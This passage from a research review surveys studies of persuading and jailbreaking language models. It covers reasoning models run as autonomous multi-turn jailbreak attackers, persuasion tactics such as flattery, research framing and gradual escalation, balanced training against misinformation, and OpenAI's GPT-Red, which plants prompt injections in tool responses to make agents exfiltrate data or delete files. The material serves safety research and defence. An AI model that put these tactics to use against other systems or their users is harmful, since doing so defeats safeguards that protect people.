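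A rival explanation is that some cues make the request look legitimate. A question is more likely to have an innocent purpose if an expert or many people ask it, and a model that considers this is weighing evidence, even if the evidence is false. Social proof fits this explanation well, but authority fits less well because it added only 10 points, though it should be one of the clearest signs of a legitimate purpose. Urgency, praise and favours also raised compliance a little, though they are not evidence of a good purpose. Legitimacy may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

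The effect of commitment could have a simpler explanation than anything like a wish to be consistent. Once a conversation contains a full answer to one question, another full answer is a natural way to continue it. A similar dispute took place in PNAS over a different experiment, in which GPT-4o shifted its stated views to match what it had just written. Critics called these shifts "context window effects", meaning that the model was just responding to the text in the conversation. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected that explanation and presented new data, while stressing that they had never claimed the model was sentient.

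In the published example of the reciprocity prompts, the user supplies related technical material in both the treatment and control versions. The control succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 47% for the plain request, so related material in the conversation is apparently not enough to raise the success rate much. In the commitment prompts, it may matter that the model wrote the earlier answer itself, although the two sets of prompts differ in other ways too.

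Several of the published examples also cast the model as a character in a short scene, in both the treatment and control versions. Its reply may therefore reflect what that character would plausibly do for a relative or an expert. This fits the paper's explanation, because the model would still be drawing on patterns in human writing, but it would be predicting how a persuaded person behaves rather than being persuaded itself.

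Further experiments could separate these explanations. Testing a model before and after training on human ratings would show how much each stage contributes. Adding clear evidence of a legitimate purpose to both prompts would show whether the persuasive cue still makes a difference.

### When a model identifies the tactic

The models sometimes identified the persuasion attempt in their written reasoning. In the liking condition, for instance, one model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro said in the interview with Dolan that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, though they gave no figures for this either.

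The researchers also said that they had to write prompts with less conspicuous cues for the newer models. The 16-point average therefore comes from prompts that specialists in persuasion prepared carefully, and cruder prompts might have had no effect or backfired. If the researchers chose wordings partly because they worked, the average also overstates what a typical persuasive message would achieve.

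Meincke and colleagues expect persuaders to keep adapting as models get better at spotting their tactics. In this study, people did this by hand and produced seven pairs of prompts.

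## Reasoning models as unsupervised attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak other models through persuasion, then let them hold whole conversations without further human help. The headline success rate was 97.14%. *Nature Communications* published the study in February 2026.

A reasoning model can plan its next message in working notes that the target never sees. In PAIR, the target saw only the latest version of a single message. The target in this study saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to a request over several turns. Zeng and colleagues could not test this because they used single messages.

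### The conversations

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacked nine targets: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 30B.

Hagendorff and colleagues used Grok 3 to write 70 harmful requests and checked them by hand. The requests cover violence, cybercrime, other illegal activities, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. The attacker received each request as a goal and had to work out how to raise it with the target. Every conversation opened with a neutral greeting and ran for ten turns. Pairing each of four attackers with each of nine targets on all 70 requests produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

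No one supervised the attackers during a conversation, but the researchers had told them beforehand that the attack would take several turns, suggested persuasion tactics and advised them on handling refusals. The researchers had refined this instruction through extensive pretesting. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed.

This qualifies the paper's claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking accessible to non-experts. Someone with experience had to write the instruction, although anyone who obtained it could reuse it with little skill. Hagendorff and colleagues have not published the instruction, the 70 requests or the conversations, but they share them with researchers on reasonable request.

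### The harm scale and the judges

Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5. A 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak. The paper reports the average of the three scores, which is 5 only if all three models gave a 5.

The judges' intraclass correlation, which gives credit for scores that are close, averaged 0.883, where 1 is perfect. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce, averaged only 0.516. Exact agreement matters because success depends on reaching the top score. If all three judges had to award a 5, however, their disagreements would tend to lower the success rate. The three authors also scored 100 replies, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.925 with the judges' averages.

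Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, while Grok 3 helped write the requests and was also a target and a judge. Using three judges limits the influence of any one model's bias. The judges could not establish whether the advice would work, and the authors checked only some of it, so a score of 5 means that a reply looked usable.

### Plain requests and a non-reasoning attacker

In one control experiment, the researchers put the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies most often, to three of the requests (4.28%). In the conversations, the three stronger attackers got average scores per turn between 1.7 and 2.2. More tries alone would not raise the average, so the difference is good evidence that the conversations made the replies more harmful.

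The other control tested whether the attacker needed to be a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, received the same instruction and attacked the nine targets with ten of the requests. Only four of the 900 replies scored 5, and the average score was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 on the full set. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

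That conclusion is too strong for a test of one non-reasoning model. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model but averaged only 0.55, so reasoning is not enough by itself. The control also looks weaker at four successes in 900 replies than it would under the headline measure, which counts requests. Those four replies could belong to as many as four of the ten requests, a success rate of 40%.

### What the 97.14% counts

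The paper defines its success rate as the number of cases that reached the maximum score divided by the number of benchmark items, expressed as a percentage. The overall rate is 97.14%, or 68 of 70, because the attackers "achieved the highest harm score in all benchmark items except two". An item therefore counts as broken if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets in any of the ten turns, which gave each item 360 chances to be broken.

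As in Zeng and colleagues' ten-round test, so many chances can produce a high total even if few replies succeed. The share of replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These shares are not a fair measure of the attack either, because a gradual attack may need several harmless turns before it succeeds.

The headline rate matters to someone who wants a harmful answer from any model, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know how safe one model is. A survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), describes the result as "a 97.14% overall success rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that 97% of conversations succeeded.

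The rates for single attackers and targets follow the same rule, but with fewer attempts per item. An attacker's rate is the share of the 70 items on which it broke at least one of the nine targets, and a target's rate is the share on which at least one of the four attackers broke it. The confidence intervals in the preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), are consistent with this reading because they are as wide as expected for 70 items. The rate for single conversations would be lower than most of these figures.

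### How the attackers differed

| Attacker | Items broken on at least one target | Average harm score per turn | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini were only two items apart, too few to rank them, but they behaved very differently after a success. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for harmful information, sometimes because it recognised the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds, and sometimes because it drifted into summarising the target's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting explanations and practical detail, so its conversations stayed harmful or became more so, and it had the highest average score.

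Persistence therefore affects how much harmful material an attacker extracts more than whether it extracts any. The average score is also a poor measure of persuasive skill, because an attacker that stops after one complete answer lowers its average.

Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, although its instruction forbade this. At other times it confused the two roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Its low score reflects these errors more than the targets' ability to resist a competent attacker.

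### Which targets resisted

| Target | Items broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

The average of these seven rates is 52%. DeepSeek-V3 alone accounts for 63 of the 68 broken items, so the overall rate would have been at least 90% even if the other eight targets had never failed.

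Claude 4 Sonnet gave a reply with the top harm score on only two items. Its advantage appeared only under persuasion. On plain requests, its average harm score of 0.457 was the third highest of the nine targets. It refused in 50.18% of its replies to the attackers, compared with 4.18% for DeepSeek-V3. The study didn't include harmless conversations, so it can't show whether Claude also refuses harmless requests more often.

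Some of the weaker targets added disclaimers to their replies, for example that the content was fictional or educational. These disclaimers don't make the instructions that follow less usable. Grok 3 added them in 60.29% of replies, Qwen3 30B in 53% and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.39%.

### The tactics

Research assistants read a sample of the conversations and grouped the attackers' tactics into nine families. Gemini 2.5 Flash added a tenth and then labelled all the attackers' messages. A message could contain several tactics or none.

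| Tactic family | Share of attackers' messages |
|---|---|
| Flattery and building rapport | 84.75% |
| Educational or research framing | 68.56% |
| Hypothetical framing | 65.67% |
| Dense technical jargon | 44.42% |

These figures measure how often the attackers used a tactic, not how well it worked. In Meincke and colleagues' test, praise had one of the smallest effects. The attackers may have used flattery often because the instruction suggested it or because chat models tend to be complimentary.

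The labelling also treated each message separately, so it missed tactics that develop over several turns, such as gradual escalation, which Hagendorff and colleagues list among the main reasons the attacks succeeded. They found that the attackers could choose and combine tactics freely but mostly followed the ones in their instruction and showed little additional creativity, so they did little to fill the gaps in a human-made list. OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained specifically for attacking, is a better test of whether an attacker can find new tactics.

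### A standing instruction to refuse

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence. They appended a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for, encouraged or escalated towards harm. In tests against DeepSeek-R1 on ten of the requests, five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply, and the average harm score fell from 1.844 to 0.855.

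As with the non-reasoning attacker, the result looks better counted by replies than by requests. Five successes could mean that half of the ten requests still succeeded against at least one target. An instruction this broad might also make a model refuse legitimate questions from a nurse or a novelist, and the researchers leave its effect on helpfulness to future work.

### The claim of "alignment regression"

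Hagendorff and colleagues argue that as models improve at reasoning and planning, they also get better at undermining the safeguards of other models, especially older and less capable ones. They call this "alignment regression", and it can happen even if each new model behaves better than the last, as long as people can still direct it to attack. Developers often expect more capable models to be easier to align, meaning easier to train to behave as intended, but by this argument progress may also have the opposite effect.

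To test whether newer models are a growing threat to older ones, researchers would need to run attackers from successive generations, ideally from the same developer, against the same targets with the same instruction and number of turns. If success rose with each generation, the threat would be growing. A second test would pair the newest attackers with the newest targets, because targets may get better at resisting manipulation just as fast.

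The study makes neither comparison. Its four attackers come from four developers and roughly the same period, and it doesn't relate their success to any measure of capability. The contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 comes closest, but it is only one pair, and the weaker model was tested on only ten requests. The paper says in one passage that its findings "foreshadow" alignment regression and in another that it documents such regression. "Foreshadow" fits the evidence better.

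Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide much of the missing comparison in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the attackers' safety training to prevent refusals, then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target with four existing attack methods, including PAIR and a version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewriting. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

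More capable models were better attackers, but they were also harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues defined as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's test scores as fractions. Their median trend for the attack success rate (ASR) was

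$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

The rate here is the share of requests on which at least one of up to 25 tries succeeded, using the best attack method for each pairing. When the attacker and target have equal scores, the formula predicts a rate of 31%. An attacker scoring 80% should succeed on about 68% of requests against a target scoring 62%. With the roles reversed, the rate should be about 9%.

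This supports half of the regression claim, because an unchanged model that stays in use becomes easier to break as stronger attackers appear. But the same trend counts against a general decline in safety, because new targets are also more capable, which helps them resist. Safety training also matters independently of capability. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their test scores predicted, but later Llama releases lost this advantage.

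Newer releases of a target model are not always safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared releases within four model families and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These changes reflect the targets' own resistance, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues describe the effect of better attackers.

### Tests with 2026 models

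The models in the *Nature Communications* study date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Later studies have tested newer models with different methods, so their success rates can't be compared directly with the 97.14%. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the measured success of multi-turn attacks depends substantially on the judge and on how much searching the attacker may do.

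*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios about the security of AI agents. Attacks succeeded in 108 of 945 contests, or 11.4%. The rate was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. These rates are per contest, so pooling many pairings doesn't raise them.

The totals combine scenarios with very different results. In a later round with Opus as the only attacker, false authority succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. When the task was to protect a secret, Opus failed in 38 of 60, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. A single ranking of targets, like the one in the 2026 paper by Hagendorff and colleagues, may therefore depend heavily on what the attacker is trying to obtain.

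Long conversations may also matter less than that paper suggests. In *ADVERSA* (2026), whose targets included GPT-5.2, four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Gradual escalation can't explain those three, although 15 conversations are too few to establish a pattern.

The largest test of newer models is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which used 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. The attackers were open models stripped of their safety training, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judges confirmed it. The attackers used two methods. In tree search, the attacker develops several versions of a message and drops the weak ones. In the other method, it rewrites a request persuasively once, without feedback from the target.

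| Target, oldest first | Tree search | Single persuasive rewrite | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst, mostly because it was much more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5. Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from leaving many messages unanswered. Among answered messages, Fable 5's rate under tree search was 9.7%, close to Opus 4.8's 10.1%. Its rate under persuasion was still much lower than Fable 5.1's, at 0.7% compared with 9.5%.

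Franco switched to a newer attacker model for the tests of Fable 5.1, so the higher rate could come from weaker safeguards in the target, a stronger attacker or both. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would distinguish between these explanations, but Franco has not yet done so.

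## Training models to resist bad persuasion and accept good correction

A model can refuse a jailbreak regardless of the arguments for it, but it can't treat every challenge to a factual answer as an attack, because some challenges are valid. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models changed their answers 84.5% of the time when given casual but assertive objections, abandoning correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

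In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) treated resisting bad persuasion and accepting good correction as one training problem. They argued that a model trained only to resist would also reject true corrections, a fault similar to over-refusal in safety training. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), gives the model examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion.

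### How small models produced the training data

The examples came from conversations between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, about trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered without seeing the other's reply, because otherwise the second model tended to adopt the first one's answer, leaving no disagreement to discuss.

The models then alternated between persuading and listening. The persuader wrote several replies to the same message, using logic in one, emotion in another and a claim to expertise in a third. The listener wrote one reply when told to hold firm and another when told to defer. Each reply started a new branch, so every question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

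Each reply $y$ then received a score:

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)} s(y')$$

The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The set $c(y)$ contains the replies that come directly after $y$, so a reply's score also rises with every right answer further along its branches. The researchers paired alternative replies to the same message and marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They kept only pairs whose replies gave different answers. Examples of resistance were more common, so they discarded some to balance the data.

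The resulting pairs also trained a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. It first learned to imitate the preferred replies. A second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compared the preferred reply $y^w$ with the rejected reply $y^l$ in each pair. In its standard form, the loss for a conversation $x$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right).$$

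$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy saved before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly departures from the copy count. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The small models did not need more knowledge than the large one, because the answer key determined which replies were right.

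### One pair in each direction

In a hypothetical example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, and Sydney is a common mistake.

| | Resisting | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier answer | Canberra | Sydney |
| Partner's argument | Sydney is the largest and best-known city | Parliament sits in Canberra |
| Preferred reply | Keeps Canberra | Changes to Canberra |
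| Rejected reply | Changes to Sydney | Keeps Sydney |
| Scores | 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the resisting pair, the preferred reply scores 1 for its own answer and 2 more because the partner switches to Canberra in both replies that follow. The rejected reply scores 0, and the branch ends there because the models now agree. The accepting pair comes at the last turn, so each reply is scored only on its own answer.

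The scoring rule can favor keeping a wrong answer over correcting it. If the accepting pair came one turn earlier, changing to Canberra would still score only 1, because agreement ends the branch. Keeping Sydney would score 0 at that turn but gain a point each time the partner repeated the right answer, so two repetitions would make it the preferred reply. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not discuss this, and their results suggest that it did not happen often enough to stop the training from working.

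### Resist-only, accept-only and balanced training

The researchers compared balanced training with training on only one kind of pair. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs. In the first test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the second, the model was only asked whether it was sure. The last two columns come from new trivia conversations in which the partner was wrong half the time and right the other half.

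| Training | Adopts the false answer | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training gave the lowest rate of misinformation, but the trained model accepted only 13.7% of true corrections. The method would have looked best if the study had reported only the misinformation rate. The model's accuracy before any challenge also fell sharply, because in some runs it stopped answering questions. This probably also explains why it kept fewer right answers than the untrained model in the trivia conversations.

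Balanced training did less for the smaller models. It reduced the misinformation rate from 54.4% to 38.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 44.0% to 41.8% for Mistral 7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it made both models easier to mislead. The rate rose from 32.8% to 44.8% for Llama and from 31.1% to 55.2% for Mistral.

A further analysis by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggests why. The probabilities that the trained Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its own answer and to its partner's were enough to predict with 95.9% accuracy whether it would change its answer. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference.

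The training therefore seems to make a model compare how plausible the answers are. This protects it against an assertive tone but gives little weight to the quality of the argument. The model may still reject a true correction because it is surprising or accept a falsehood because it is familiar. TruthfulQA is full of familiar falsehoods, which may be why the smaller models did worse on it.

### Teams of models

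Models that discuss a question with each other need to be good at both resisting bad persuasion and accepting good correction. The researchers paired the 70B model with the 8B model and found that, without training, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Both had already answered independently, so the first to speak was also the first to respond to a rival answer. When the 70B model went first, the weaker model often led it away from the right answer, and the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when the 8B model went first.

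Balanced training of the 70B model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. When that model went first, its final accuracy was only 2.1 points below that of an untrained 70B model working alone. Accept-only training reduced the effect of speaking order by less than half. A resist-only 70B model disagreed with everything and lowered its partner's accuracy.

The benefit carried over to yes-or-no questions that require common-sense reasoning, where the training shrank the gap between the two speaking orders from 5.3 points to 0.8. This made the team more reliable, but the better order reached 78.5% with or without the training.

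### The same trade-off on harder questions

Trivia is a convenient subject because most questions have one short answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to academic questions from MMLU-Pro and to multiple-choice safety questions with one safe answer. They argued with the model for three turns, defending a wrong answer if its first answer was right and the right answer if its first answer was wrong. They used six techniques from Zeng and colleagues' catalogue and a seventh approach that only repeated the claimed answer.

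The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer by the end. The "cautious" instruction told it to accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information.

| Treatment | Academic: accepts true correction | Academic: misled | Safety: accepts true correction | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious instruction | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
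| Resist-only training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced training | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

The untrained model accepted nearly every correction on academic questions, whether true or false. The difference between its acceptance rates for true and false corrections is a better measure of judgement. On academic questions, this difference was 2 percentage points without training, 8 after resist-only training and 16 after balanced training. On safety questions, the untrained model was 23 points more likely to accept a false correction than a true one. Resist-only training brought the difference close to zero, and balanced training made the model 56 points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one.

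Balanced training worked well on safety questions but left the model easy to mislead on academic ones. Before any persuasion, the model answered 72% of the safety questions correctly but only 37% of the academic ones. If a trained model chooses between answers by comparing how plausible they are, it can't do so reliably on subjects where it gets most questions wrong.

Across seven open models, repeating a wrong answer without any argument misled the target 76% of the time, as often as the best of the six persuasion techniques. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the evidence-based technique raised the rate from 32% to 41%. Many smaller models apparently need to learn to resist simple repetition first.

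### Adversarial fine-tuning on six models

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* covers only resistance, but applies the same kind of training to six models. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts are hateful. Some arguments added elements such as statistics, a polite tone or a claim that the persuader was the target's supervisor. In other versions, the target was instructed to behave as if it had low self-esteem.

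The target received up to four messages, and after each one the researchers asked a separate question to check whether its answer had changed. "Robustness" is the share of initially right answers that the target still gave after all four messages. For each model, the researchers then collected cases in which it had given up a right answer, trained it on 400 of them and tested it on another 100. The training replies gave the right answer, named the persuasion tactic and stated that the answer would not change.

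For comparison, the researchers also tried an instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows average robustness across the three subjects.

| Target | No defence | Instruction only | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
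| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini is the most striking result, but the model had already reached 95.0% with the instruction alone. Fine-tuning was not substantially more effective than the instruction for any of the six models, and it was much less effective for both Llama models. The figure for Qwen 2.5 72B is hard to compare with the others because the researchers tested it after training it only on the basic arguments, without the added elements.

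The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Fine-tuning raised the robustness of Qwen 2.5 72B by 64 points on hateful posts but by only 8 on general facts. When Mistral 7B also had to state its confidence in each answer, the instruction worked better than fine-tuning (71.1% against 51.2%).

The researchers don't know why the Llama models failed to improve. They trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the open models by adjusting a small set of added parameters, so the difference in method may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead. The difference in method can't explain why Mistral improved and Llama didn't, since both were trained the same way. The paper suggests that the models' earlier training may have mattered, or that 400 examples were too few.

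Every argument in the training and the test is false, so a model that learned never to change its answer would score 100%. The researchers checked that the models still answered most questions correctly after training, but they checked this before any persuasion, so it doesn't measure openness to correction. In Tan and colleagues' study, resist-only training made a model almost impossible to mislead on safety questions and almost impossible to correct. GPT-4o-mini could have the same problem despite its high score.

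### Opinions and votes

Many attempts at persuasion concern opinions, which can't be checked against a correct answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an experiment in which ten recent models tried to change the opinion of a "voter", another language model. The voter rated its opinion before and after several rounds of conversation. Any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, and by this low standard the persuaders succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second experiment, on manipulating votes, success ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for Doubao-Seed-1.8.

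These rates don't carry over to people. An earlier version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), compared model voters with human voters. Claude 4 Sonnet moved the opinions of 93.7% of the model voters and 63.1% of the human ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute the models' compliance to training that rewards pleasing the user, and to the single "helpful assistant" character that most models adopt. Their remedy starts with 9,566 records of human behaviour. GPT-4o added an analysis of each person's personality and reasoning to show how people resist persuasion. In the first training stage, the model learned to imitate these records.

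In the second stage, the model talked with a persuader and learned by reinforcement. It produced groups of replies, and training favoured those that scored above their group's average. The reward was

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{persuade}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tag}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for keeping its position on topics it strongly supports or opposes. The other two terms have small weights and keep replies in the required structure.

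The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models and tested them against eight persuaders. The table gives the average change of opinion for three of the persuaders and the mean for all eight.

| Persuader | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.09 | 1.80 | 4.42 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.14 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.32 |
| o4-mini | 2.75 | 1.69 | 2.71 | 2.08 |
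| Mean of all eight | 3.33 | 1.34 | 3.29 | 1.68 |

The report gives average reductions of 62.36% for the smaller model and 48.94% for the larger one. The first figure assumes a starting average of 3.56, but the eight values listed average 3.33, which makes the reduction about 60%. The benefit also varied by persuader. For the 32B model, opinion change fell by two thirds against Claude but by less than a quarter against o4-mini, which went from one of the weaker persuaders to the strongest.

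The report gives no vote-manipulation results for the models after training, and it doesn't test the trained models against any of the ten newer persuaders. Scores on coding and science tests held up, but those tests don't measure whether a model still responds to good reasons. It may not, because the reward is higher when a model keeps a strong opinion, even if the argument against it is sound. The balanced training that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues designed would not solve this, because it needs a known right answer to determine when a model should give way. For opinions, someone would have to judge the arguments instead.

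### New persuaders and new subjects

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues come closest to testing a defence on unfamiliar persuasion. They took the questions and the persuasion method for their misinformation experiment from another research group. But they had also used that group's three kinds of appeal in training, so the test messages were new but used familiar types of tactics. Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker partner in their team experiments, was also one of the two models that wrote the training conversations.

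Tan and colleagues used the same seven approaches in training and testing, mostly with messages from the same model. In the January 2026 study, GPT-4o wrote all the arguments for both training and testing. The Shanghai report has the widest range of persuaders in its final test, but it does not specify which of them, if any, were also used in training.

There is even less evidence about subjects that were not in the training data. Training on trivia helped with common-sense questions and, for the 70B model, with questions about common misconceptions. The January 2026 study trained on a mix of facts, medicine and hateful posts, and Tan and colleagues trained on both academic and safety questions. Neither tested a new subject. The Shanghai report does not say whether its test topics were new to the models.

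A stricter experiment would leave out whole subjects and tactics during training and use them only in the final test. The same persuader would argue for true and false answers in the same style, so that the model being tested could not tell them apart by tone. The persuader should also be able to improve. Tan and colleagues and the January 2026 study used messages written in advance. The persuaders in the other two studies could respond within a conversation, but none was trained on its failed attempts so that it could find a better approach.

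## OpenAI's GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that learns from its failed attempts. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 and uses it internally to find prompt injections that work on its models and to train new models to resist them. The attacker learned through self-play, competing against a group of defenders that trained at the same time. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The company calls this the largest documented safety training run.

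### What GPT-Red can change and see

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. An indirect injection sits in outside content that an agent reads while working, such as an email. A direct injection comes from the user and tries to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI teaches its models to rank instructions by source, with system instructions first, followed by the developer's, the user's, and finally text returned by tools.

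For an indirect injection, GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a small set of ordinary files. A tool response is what an agent gets back when it runs a search, opens an email or calls a program. If the agent is preparing slides, GPT-Red might alter a market report the agent has downloaded. GPT-Red can't alter the user's standing instructions or how the search tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text. It also receives a goal, such as getting the agent to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

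Before it commits to an attack, GPT-Red can query the defender a limited number of times. It saves a draft in a file, and a tool inserts the draft into the scenario, runs the defender and reports what happened. The feedback may include everything the defender wrote and did, comments from judges, and the probabilities the defender gave to its words. GPT-Red then edits the draft or writes a short program to test many variants at once.

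OpenAI tested how much these queries help an attacker that had not been trained in the method. The attacker succeeded in more scenarios when it revised its draft after each query than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI says these conditions are those of a realistic attacker. The restrictions on editing are realistic, since someone who plants a message in an email or web page controls little else. The feedback is less realistic, because it gives GPT-Red the same advantage over outsiders that OpenAI's earlier browser-agent attacker had. GPT-Red's success rates therefore probably overstate what outsiders could achieve.

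### One round of training

Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a goal for the attacker and the place where the attack will go, usually a tool response. It also gives the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. The attacker drafts and tests messages, then submits one. The system discards the test runs.
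4. Programs and language models check whether the attack is legitimate. If it isn't, the reward is zero.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The system scores whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI made most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary work, including web research, reading email and calendars, and coding. It interrupts the task at one point and lets the attacker edit what the defender is about to read. This produces many realistic scenarios, and their range can grow as OpenAI trains its models on new kinds of work.

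Without the check in step 4, the attacker could win by changing something no outsider could reach, and the defender would learn nothing useful from losing. Beutel and colleagues had a similar problem when their attackers learned to trigger a content filter and ignored the goal. OpenAI may require an attack to keep the format of the tool response or stay under a certain length. An attacker that replaces an image must preserve the facts the user needs. In jailbreak scenarios, the system rejects messages that contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate or rework it.

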